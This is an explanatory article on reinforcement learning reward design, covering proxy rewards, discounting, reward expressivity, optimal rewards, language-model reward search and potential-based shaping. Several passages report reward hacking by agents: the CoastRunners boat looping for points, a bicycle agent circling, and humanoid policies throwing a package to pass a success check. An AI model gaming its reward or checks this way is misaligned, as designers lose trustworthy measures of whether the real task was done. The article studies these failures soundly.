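# Separating the Task Objective from the Designer's Feedback in Reinforcement Learning

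## What a task asks for and what the agent is told

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The designer chooses the rewards and hopes that an agent that collects a lot of reward will also do what the designer wants, but sometimes it does something else.

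*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post, describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. OpenAI trained the agent on the points, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Although it never finished the race, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

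In CoastRunners, circling the lagoon earns more points than completing the course in the normal way, so the agent had found the better behaviour by the only number it received. That number was its training reward, which an agent receives at each step while learning. It did not match the task objective, which is what the designer wants achieved, whether or not anyone has written it down. Designers often cannot capture exactly what they want, as OpenAI remarks, so they use a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for an objective that they cannot score directly during training. The points in CoastRunners were a proxy that failed, although proxy rewards often work well.

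### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning theory divides time into steps, $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ At each step the agent is in a state $s_t$, which describes its situation. For the boat, the state is roughly its position, its speed and which targets are standing. The agent takes an action $a_t$, such as steering left. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$, a single number. The agent chooses actions using a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning consists of changing this policy.

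One run from start to end is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. When the agent enters a terminal state, the episode ends and the agent receives no more reward. The return $G(\tau)$ is the total reward along the trajectory. Either the environment or the policy can be random, so the same policy can produce different returns. Researchers therefore compare policies by expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories a policy might produce, weighted by their probabilities.

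Many algorithms multiply each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so a reward $k$ steps away counts for $\gamma^k$ times its full value.

A Markov decision process (MDP) combines most of this in one mathematical object. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as $M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, S_0 \rangle$, where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, $P$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, $R$ is the reward function that assigns a number to each such move, and $S_0$ is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

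### Two sums over the same rewards

An MDP is not yet a task, on this account. A task is an MDP together with a performance metric $F$, a function that takes a finished policy and returns a score. The agent meanwhile maximises something that van Seijen and his co-authors call the learning metric, $F_l$. A more general name for it is the training objective: the quantity the algorithm in fact maximises, given the training reward and everything else the designer has set. In the usual case the two are

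$$F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{h-1}\big] \quad\text{and}\quad F_l(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the expected value when the agent follows policy $\pi$ in the given MDP, and $h$, the horizon, is the number of steps over which somebody scores the policy. $F$ is a finite sum because nobody can watch a policy forever. It is undiscounted because a point late in a game is usually worth as much as a point early on. The 2015 work that made deep reinforcement learning famous on Atari video games, for instance, reported undiscounted scores with a limit of five minutes per game.

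Training the agent to maximise $F$ itself would be harder, partly because of the deadline. With a deadline, the best action depends on the time left as well as the state. For example, a boat with two seconds left should go for the nearest target. Without a deadline, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, which makes learning considerably simpler. Discounting also avoids some of the difficulties of optimising an undiscounted sum directly. Van Seijen and colleagues therefore treat $\gamma$ as a setting to tune for better performance on the real objective.

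This convenience has a drawback, as an invented example shows. Suppose a boat receives a reward of −1 at every step until it crosses the finish line, so that its undiscounted return is minus the number of steps it took, and suppose the judges stop the clock after 1,000 steps. A safe route always takes 500 steps. A risky route takes 100 steps half the time and strands the boat permanently the other half. Under $F$, the safe route scores −500 and the risky route scores −550, the average of −100 and −1,000, so the safe route is better.

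With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of −1 per step over $n$ steps adds up to $-(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$, which is −63.4 for 100 steps, −99.3 for 500 steps and −100 for a boat that never finishes. The risky route now averages −81.7, which is better than the safe route's −99.3. The reward for each step is unchanged, but the discounted sum hardly changes after a few hundred steps, so getting stranded is penalised barely more than taking the safe route. An algorithm that maximises $F_l$ perfectly will therefore strand half its boats.

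If these were the only two routes, the loss would be 50 points of $F$. This is the metric gap, the true return lost because the best policy for the training objective is not the best policy for the performance metric. A policy's true return is the total it earns when scored by $F$, without any feedback added to help learning, and its training return is the total it earns under the training reward. An algorithm may also fail to find the best policy for its training objective. The optimisation gap is the difference in true return between that best policy and the one the algorithm learned. A better algorithm can close the optimisation gap, but when the loss comes from the metric gap, it will only settle on the wrong route more reliably.

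In the invented race, the rewards expressed the objective and only the way they were summed was wrong. In CoastRunners, the rewards themselves were wrong, and no choice of $\gamma$ would have made points for hitting targets a measure of finishing. $F$ can be wrong too, because a fallible person writes it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats any reward function a designer writes as only an observation about what the designer wants, because designers think of particular training situations when they write a reward, and the agent later meets others.

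### What the designer sets

Feedback parameters are everything the designer sets that shapes the learning signal, including the training reward and the discount factor. People in the field sort them, mostly by habit, into parts of the problem (what counts as doing well) and parts of the solution (what helps an algorithm do well).

| Feedback parameter | Usually counted as | Where the line blurs |
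|---|---|---|
| Reward terms and their weights | Problem | Designers also adjust the weights to make learning work |
| Discount factor | Both | One value may define the score while another serves the algorithm |
| Scaling (multiplying all rewards by a positive constant) | Solution | The best policies stay the same, but the course of learning may not |
| Clipping (cutting rewards off at a limit) | Solution | With limits of −1 and +1, a collision penalty of a million weighs no more than a reward of 1 for arriving |
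| Bonuses for progress or exploration | Solution | Designers often write them into the same function as the objective |
| Penalties | Either | A penalty for crashing measures an outcome; a penalty for changing lanes is advice on how to drive |
| Episode endings | Either | A finish line belongs to the race; a time limit on training runs is a convenience |

Researchers agree least about how to treat the discount factor, $\gamma$. Van Seijen and colleagues leave it out of the MDP. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) includes it in the MDP alongside the states and actions, as if it were a property of the environment. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which analyses the case where a designer has the goals and a separate agent learns, lets the designer supply either rewards and discounts separately or rewards that are already discounted. Either way, the discount is part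 of what the designer tells the agent. In his lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends separating the discount factor in the problem definition, which determines how to calculate the return when evaluating a policy, from the one in the algorithm, which makes learning more stable but moves it further from the task objective. In the deep reinforcement learning papers he has seen, the algorithm's discount factor is usually 0.99 or lower.

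The designer also has to distinguish between two kinds of episode ending. Once the boat crosses the finish line, it has no future reward to collect, but if a training run stops because time is up, the boat would have gone on collecting reward. An algorithm that treats both endings as terminal wrongly assigns zero value to what would have followed the time limit. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, count termination conditions as part of the problem specification, together with the reward function, the discount factor and the duration of a time step.

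Accounts of the boat race differ on what kind of reward the points were. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind post on agents that satisfy the letter of an objective but miss its point, describes them as a shaping reward, meaning reward added to guide learning rather than to measure success. In OpenAI's own account, they were the game's ordinary score, which the team had taken for a fair measure of racing. OpenAI's account seems the one to trust because it is first-hand. The difference matters in practice because a designer can remove a shaping reward and still have the real one, whereas removing the points would have left OpenAI with no reward at all.

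### Where the reward comes from

Textbooks usually introduce reinforcement learning with a diagram of two boxes, the agent and the environment. An arrow labelled "action" runs from the agent to the environment, and two arrows labelled "state" and "reward" run back. The diagram shows the flow of signals accurately, but it also suggests that reward is a natural part of the world that exists before any agent arrives to collect it.

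Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, examines several well-known systems and finds that people designed the reward in each. In Cart Pole, a classic exercise, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Its reward is in the same code as the simulated physics, but somebody decided that a longer balance is better and wrote the reward function. In Go, the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, but human rule sets disagree in rare cases about who has won, so the makers of AlphaGo had to pick a version of the rules that a computer can score. For the video game Dota, OpenAI's team rewarded a weighted mixture of game signals, using weights set by experts on the game. When the team tried rewarding only wins and losses, training ran about ten times slower. Sony AI first rewarded its Gran Turismo racing agent for progress round the track. The agent learned to follow a fast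 enough opponent, which earned it progress without risking a collision, so the team added a reward for overtaking.

All four rewards involve human choices, but of different kinds. The Go team was defining what counts as winning, while the Dota weights were there largely to speed up learning. The two-box diagram uses the same arrow for both, so a reader can't tell from the arrow alone whether a reward defines success or helps the agent learn.

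In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues redraw the diagram for a related reason. The usual version puts the "critic" that issues rewards in the environment, which is misleading for animals because their reward signals all arise inside their bodies. So they split the environment into external and internal parts and place the critic in the internal part. The designer of an artificial agent has to build that internal part too.

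Mathewson points out that keeping the reward outside the agent lets researchers compare many agents fairly against a single definition of success, which they cannot do once each agent carries its own. This holds as long as the reward really is the definition of success, but the convention makes it easy not to ask whether it is. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) is unusually careful to list the environment, the performance function and the set of available agents as separate parts of a problem, but even it states that mentioning an environment implies that a reward function has been selected. Knox and colleagues count four paragraphs in the field's standard textbook on how to design a reward when no performance metric is known. They also studied ten papers on autonomous driving in depth and found that nine lacked details of the problem specification,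 which they learned only by corresponding with the papers' authors.

### Evaluation and guidance

Reward serves two purposes, which Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, call evaluation and guidance. The designer's objective reward expresses preferences over what the agent does, while the agent's own reward is a parameter that steers its learning or planning. Designers conventionally use one function for both. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, call such a reward "confounded", though they grant that requiring a single function is a powerful and simple constraint and that dropping it complicates design.

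The reward function that defines the task and the one the agent learns from can differ by accident or on purpose. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the accidental case, in which the designer's preferences are a function $r^*$ that is too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy $\hat{r}$ that only approximates it. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an expert deliberately replaces the original reward $\overline{R}$ with a designed one, $\widehat{R}$, so that the agent learns faster. Many reward functions can lead to the same optimal behaviour, so such a replacement can be harmless.

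Feedback that favours the wrong policy can do harm in two ways. A designer may train on it, or somebody may use it to judge a policy or the algorithm that produced the policy. In CoastRunners, the points favoured the lagoon. OpenAI came close to making both mistakes, because it had put the game into an internal benchmark for measuring how well reinforcement learning systems play racing games. On that benchmark, an algorithm that discovers the lagoon scores higher than one that learns to finish the race.

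Whether this ranking is wrong depends on what we want to evaluate. Krakovna and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole can be a good sign in research on algorithms, since it shows that the algorithm is good at maximising whatever reward it receives. But it isn't evidence that the agent is a good racing driver.

The second error can also occur when training has gone well, and it is harder to notice because the reward curve rises. Knox reports on eight driving papers that added shaping rewards. None explicitly described those rewards separately from the true reward, and three gave their results as accumulated reward. A rising curve in one of those three papers could mean better driving or just more shaping reward.

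## Whether the reward should simply state the objective

If a training reward can lead an agent away from the task objective, the obvious remedy is a reward that states only the objective. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, recommend roughly this. They say a designer should use reward to tell the agent what to achieve and let it find out how. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives the usual reason. Designers rarely know the best behaviour well enough to program it, because it is hard to compute or because they don't know the environment, so giving the agent a goal and letting it plan or learn is more robust. Under this advice, a chess program would be rewarded for winning and penalised for losing. An extra reward for capturing the queen would tell the program how to play, and it could collect that reward while losing games.

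The advice assumes that a designer can express any objective as a reward. Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis: everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Whether this is true is largely a mathematical question. Even where it is true, rewarding the objective directly may not produce the best agent.

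### What a Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has to find a reward function that conveys her task to Bob, a learning agent who maximises reward. She may use only a Markov reward, the standard kind in reinforcement learning. It depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but on nothing earlier.

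A task can be more than a goal. In a grid with a goal square and a fire, "reach the goal quickly" picks out the best behaviour, but it doesn't say whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. Abel and colleagues therefore let Alice describe her task in any of three ways:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** The reward must give all of them the same expected return from the start state, and every other policy less.
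- **An ordering of policies.** Alice might rank some as great, some as good and some as bad, and leave the rest unranked. The expected returns must follow her ranking.
- **An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length.** For example, Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else to get to a halfway point in under twenty.

For each kind of description, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. The main example has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Alice accepts only policies that take a different action in each state, an XOR ("exclusive or") pattern. If $\pi_{ij}$ is the policy that takes $a_i$ in $s_0$ and $a_j$ in $s_1$, Alice accepts $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ and rejects $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$.

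The difficulty is easiest to see if either action always moves the agent to the other state. Starting in $s_0$, the agent then alternates between the two states, and the discounted return of $\pi_{ij}$ is

$$V_{ij} = \frac{R(s_0,a_i) + \gamma R(s_1,a_j)}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Each return is one term for $s_0$ plus one term for $s_1$. The sums $V_{12} + V_{21}$ and $V_{11} + V_{22}$ contain the same four terms, so they are equal. Suppose Alice finds a reward under which $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ both earn the highest possible return, $v$. Then $V_{11} + V_{22} = 2v$. Neither $\pi_{11}$ nor $\pi_{22}$ can earn more than $v$, so both earn exactly $v$. Any reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too. Abel and colleagues find that changing the discount factor or the way actions move the agent doesn't help.

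A more natural task with the same problem is "always walk in the same direction, whichever you like" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position. The reward for stepping north can't depend on whether the previous step was also north.

Such tasks also arise outside contrived cases. The team drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, for small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, although the team warns that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

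Alice can at least check whether any reward expresses her task. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights reflect how often and how soon the policy visits each state and takes each action. Her demands are therefore linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, and linear programming can find a suitable reward or show that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. But the answer holds only for the environment she analysed. A task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them, so a designer who doesn't know where the agent will work may be unable to write a suitable reward.

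Part of the problem is the state, not the reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* reports that follow-up work resolved the XOR case by constructing a richer state. For instance, if the grid walker's state includes its last move, a Markov reward can be higher when the walker repeats that move.

### When the reward hypothesis holds

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* starts from preferences instead of policies. Somebody compares histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and also gambles between histories. Four of the conditions it places on these preferences are the classical axioms of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern:

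- **Completeness:** for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** preferences do not run in circles.
- **Independence:** if the person prefers A to B, mixing both with the same chance of C does not change that.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that satisfy all four have a utility function $u$, whose expected value ranks every gamble correctly. A designer could then define the reward for each step as the utility that the step adds. But this reward may depend on everything that happened before, so it isn't generally Markov. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. In terms of utility, it states that for any opening event $t$ and any two continuations $A$ and $B$,

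$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1,$$

where $t \cdot A$ means $t$ followed by $A$. What has already happened may reduce how much the person cares about the choice between $A$ and $B$, but it can't reverse the preference. The paper's main theorem is that the five axioms hold if and only if some Markov reward $r$ and discount $\gamma$ satisfy $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)u(h)$ for every history $h$ and rank all the gambles correctly.

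The XOR task fails the fifth axiom. After taking $a_1$ in the first state, Alice wants $a_2$ next, and after taking $a_2$ she wants $a_1$, so the first event reverses her preference.

In this theorem, the preferences determine the discount. If someone doesn't mind delay, $\gamma(t) = 1$ throughout, and no reward function with a discount of 0.99 can exactly represent what that person wants.

Some ordinary goals also violate independence. Suppose a taxi operator wants as many fares as possible, provided that average energy use stays under a limit. Plan A meets the limit. Plan B brings in more fares but exceeds it, so the operator prefers A. If a coin toss instead decides each day between the chosen plan and a plan C that uses very little energy, both mixtures meet the limit on average. The mixture with B brings in more fares, so the operator now prefers it, and independence forbids this reversal.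 The paper shows that such constrained goals can also violate continuity.

Risk aversion can violate the fifth axiom. In the paper's example, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. A designer who cares enough about keeping the total steady wants the agent to choose the opposite of what it received, and a reward that ignores the past can't express that preference. As with XOR, a richer state solves the problem.

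These results carry over to the usual case, where a designer sets the goals and a separate agent learns. The axioms apply to the designer's preferences over what the designer observes, which may include things the agent never sees. For example, a robot's owner might reward it according to the view from a ceiling camera. If the axioms hold, some Markov reward on the designer's observations ranks policies exactly as the designer does.

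So the hypothesis is true only of goals that meet the conditions, and whether some goals meet them depends on the choice of state. But the theorem is about how a reward ranks policies, not whether a particular agent can learn a good policy from that reward. Abel and colleagues also leave learning out of their analysis.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, take learning as their starting point. They compare a designed agent with an animal. Evolution "scores" an animal by its descendants, yet the animal's own rewards are food, warmth and play. The team therefore lets a fitness function play the part of the performance metric $F$, and asks which training reward leads to the highest fitness:

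$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \langle A(r),\, E\rangle}\big[F(\tau)\big].$$

Here $A$ is a particular agent, including its algorithm and settings, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards, and $P$ is a distribution over environments. The notation $\langle A(r), E\rangle$ means the agent learns from reward $r$ in environment $E$, which produces a lifetime of behaviour, $\tau$. $F$ scores that lifetime, including the mistakes the agent makes while learning, whereas elsewhere $F$ usually scores only the finished policy.

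This is a search on two levels. On the inner level, the agent looks for behaviour that earns a lot of $r$. On the outer level, the designer tries different rewards and keeps the one whose agents score highest on $F$. Sorg calls this the optimal reward problem. As long as the candidates include a reward that copies $F$, the chosen reward can't do worse than that copy, but it takes experiments to find out whether it can do better.

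An experiment called Hungry Thirsty became a standard example. The agent lives on a six-by-six grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is in one corner and water in another, chosen at random at the start of the agent's life and then fixed. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink, though its moves sometimes fail. Eating removes hunger for one step. Drinking removes thirst until it returns, with probability 0.1 at each step. A thirsty agent can't eat. $F$ is the number of steps, out of a lifetime of 75,000, on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking doesn't directly increase $F$.

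The agent used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated future reward for each action in each state and corrects the entries as it goes. The team tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. The best was:

| Agent's condition | Contribution to $F$ | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
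| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, and while hungry it loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty. Using this penalty contradicts the textbook advice, since it amounts to telling the agent to drink on the way to eating. Every reward that beat the best copy of $F$ included a penalty for thirst, and performance peaked sharply when the penalty was 0.04. Some of the other rewards kept the agent free of thirst for much longer, but they made not being thirsty so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

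Even among rewards that copied $F$, performance depended on the values chosen. A reward of zero for hunger and a positive number for its absence did very badly. Allowing a negative number for hunger helped. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent's initial estimates are close to zero, so if ordinary steps bring a negative reward, actions it has already tried look worse than actions it hasn't, and it explores.

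### Why a limited agent can gain

A trained policy falls short of the best possible true return by the metric gap plus the optimisation gap. Training on $F$ removes the metric gap but not the optimisation gap. A different reward can be worth using if it reduces the optimisation gap by more than the metric gap it introduces. An agent that always finds the best behaviour for its reward has no optimisation gap, so no reward can do better for it than $F$.

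Sorg argues that if nothing limits the designer's choice of agent, the best agent that uses $F$ as its reward already achieves the highest possible expected $F$, so a new reward can't improve on it. But real agents have limited time, memory and knowledge, and for them the best reward does at least as well as $F$ and may do better.

Sorg tested this with an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead. A bird on a three-by-three grid looks for a worm, which reappears at the end of a different corridor each time the bird eats it. The bird can see the worm, but from some squares it must look eight steps ahead to find a plan that reaches the worm. Sorg considered rewards that combined eating with a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently from its current square. A bird that planned zero steps ahead acted at random under any reward. When the bird planned eight or more steps ahead,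 rewarding only eating worked best. The bonus helped at planning depths between these, because it made the bird search systematically when it couldn't plan far enough ahead to reach the worm.

More computing power doesn't help every limited agent. In another version of this experiment, described in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh and colleagues hid the worm until the bird was on its square. The bird could plan ahead without limit, but its learned model treated what it saw as the complete state, so the model predicted worms where the bird had eaten before. With eating as its only reward, the bird usually got stuck and averaged about one worm in 10,000 steps. Moving at random yielded about 61 worms, and the best combination of eating and the bonus for neglected actions yielded about 409. Potential-based shaping, the subject of the next section, couldn't have produced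 this gain, because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged and the bird needed to change its behavior permanently.

When an agent has little time to learn, the best reward can even reverse the designer's preferences. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment, a worm is worth 0.04 and a fish is worth 1. Worms are easy to find and eat, but to catch a fish the agent must carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward was positive for eating worms and strongly negative for eating fish, because an agent could learn to fish but didn't have enough time left to make up for what it lost while learning. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward was negative for worms and positive for fish. Agents trained on the designer's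 own values switched to fishing only when their lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

The switching point also moved when Sorg changed how often the agent acted at random. The best reward thus depends on the whole learning context, and a reward tuned for one algorithm may be poor for another. To compare rewards with $F$, Singh's team ran complete lifetimes under each of thousands of rewards, which is practical on a small grid but not for most robots.

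### Fast learning with the same best policy

A more cautious approach is to change the reward only in ways that preserve the best policy. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) fix a target policy and look for the reward that teaches it fastest. They first generated about ten million random rewards for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava. Only about 5,000 of these rewards made the target policy optimal, and Q-learning learned that policy much faster with some of them than with others.

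The team measured speed by counting the steps on which the agent's preferred action matched the target policy. They couldn't use the reward earned, because a designer can raise that by writing bigger numbers.

Their method looks for two properties. The first is a large action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best, so that small errors in the agent's estimates don't change its choice. The other is a low subjective discount. Learning is usually faster with a small discount factor, but the team treats $\gamma$ as fixed by the environment. They look instead for a reward under which the target policy would stay optimal even if $\gamma$ fell to a lower value, $\tilde\gamma$. An agent then needs less foresight to see which action is right. The search is a linear program:

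$$\max_{R,\,\delta}\ \delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q_{g}\big(s,\pi^+(s)\big) \ge Q_{g}(s,a) + \delta \quad\text{for } g = \gamma \text{ and } g = \tilde\gamma,$$

for every state $s$ and every action $a$ other than $\pi^+(s)$, with all rewards between −1 and 1. $Q_g(s,a)$ is the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and then following the target policy, with discount $g$. A solution with $\delta > 0$ guarantees that the target policy is optimal under both discounts.

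On the lava grid, the usual reward was −0.04 per step, +1 for the goal and −1 for lava. The program returned −0.0223, +0.6119 and −1 instead. With these values, the number of correct choices over 100,000 steps rose modestly, from 83,666 to 88,364. Learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount, not at the lowest possible one.

In further tests on a corridor of 60 squares, the agent learned faster with a penalty for each step than with a reward only at the goal, for the same reason that negative rewards helped in Hungry Thirsty. Adding rewards at intermediate points helped if they increased towards the goal. Equal rewards at those points slowed learning compared with having none, even though the target policy remained optimal.

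The method needs the target policy as an input, and a designer facing a new task usually doesn't have one. It also gives up the gains that Sorg found by allowing the best policy to change. But it assures the designer that an agent that learns the reward perfectly will behave as intended.

### Reward design by language models

Language models have made the outer search practical for larger tasks. Later systems followed the design of Eureka, a system from 2023. In Eureka, a language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions as programs. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each one. The system keeps the best result and gives the training statistics to the language model, which writes the next batch.

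Later systems differ in how they search. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, define the problem as Singh's team did, as finding $R^* = \arg\max_R F(\pi_R)$, where $\pi_R$ is the policy that training on $R$ produces. They describe one system from 2025 that recombines parts of candidate programs, and another that screens candidates before training. Their own system builds each reward as a weighted sum of small modules and keeps the useful modules from one round to the next. It sets the weights partly from the language model's assessment and partly from how closely each module's reward tracked performance during training. If a whole round goes badly, the system returns to the previous set. On 17 simulated tasks, it beat strong earlier methods by 25.2 percent in locomotion and 6.6 percent in manipulation.

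In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested a system called RDA on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and 4 tasks for a simulated humanoid. One baseline followed the textbook advice by training on the success criterion itself, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. It had the lowest success rate, 17 percent of tabletop trials, compared with 74 percent for rewards written by people, 87 percent for Eureka's rewards and 90 percent for RDA's.

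The optimal reward problem takes $F$ as given, however. Sorg assumes that designers understand their own preferences, though he points out that they often don't. A car-driving agent may use the hard shoulder, for example, because nobody thought to forbid it. If $F$ leaves something out, nothing leads the outer search to add it, and a better search may only find more ways to score well without it.

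In one of Lee's humanoid tasks, the instruction was to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. The benchmark's success criterion checked whether the package arrived. Policies trained on Eureka's rewards threw the package to the target. An early RDA policy leaned on the package with its torso, and within two rounds of the search it succeeded every time. A designer who used only the success rate as $F$ would have stopped at that point, because the rate could not go any higher.

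RDA uses a fuller $F$. It splits the instruction into subtasks, and a vision-language model scores each subtask from videos of each policy. When the model detected that the humanoid wasn't using both hands, RDA rewrote the reward so that forward motion counted only while both hands touched the package. A separate rating of how well the behaviour matched the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. Across the four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 on this rating and Eureka 0.47, although Eureka had a slightly higher success rate.

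The fuller $F$ moves part of the problem to the judging model. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge videos during the search and GPT-4.1 for the final ratings. Both models come from OpenAI, and a fault that both overlook could survive both the search and the final ratings.

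## Rewards added to guide learning

In the robot-arm tests, the agent that earned a reward only for success did worst. Researchers call such a reward sparse, because it is zero almost everywhere. An agent that begins by acting at random may take a very long time to reach the goal, and until it does, it gets no feedback on which actions are better. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player scores nothing until it gets past ladders and a moving skull to reach a key, and random play almost never gets that far.

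Designers therefore add shaping rewards for signs of progress. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes one explanation of why this helps, based on the number of decisions between an action and the next informative reward. When that number is small, learning time depends much more on the size of a critical region of the problem than on the rest of the problem.

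In the classic failure, from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

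A corridor is enough to reproduce the problem. Suppose an agent starts two steps from a goal worth 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step nearer the goal. Walking straight there earns one bonus on the first step, then a bonus and the goal on the second, which makes $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$. An agent that steps forward and back for ever collects the bonus on every other step:

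$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-0.81} \approx 5.26.$$

Without the bonus, the two policies would earn 0.9 and 0. The bonus has reversed their order.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that can't do this. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. The agent then receives

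$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Moving to a more promising state generally brings a bonus, and moving back costs something. To see what the added terms do to the return, discount them and add them up over $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice with the same discount, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. These terms cancel, so the sum telescopes to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the potential is bounded and the run never ends, then the first term shrinks to zero, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent can't influence. Shaping therefore shifts the expected return of every policy from a given start by the same amount. The ranking of policies doesn't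 change (policy invariance), and a policy that was nearly optimal before is still nearly optimal by the same margin.

In the corridor, let $\Phi$ be minus the distance to the goal, so the agent starts at −2.

| Behaviour | Shaped rewards | Shaped return | Unshaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 1.1, then 1 + 1 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Step forward and back for ever | 1.1, −0.8, 1.1, −0.8, … | 2.0 | 0 |
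| Stand still for ever | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, … | 2.0 | 0 |

Each shaped return is 2 higher than the unshaped one, because $-\Phi(s_0) = 2$, so the difference between reaching the goal and pacing is still 0.9. Pacing still brings shaping reward, and some of its steps look attractive on their own, but its total return is no higher than that of standing still.

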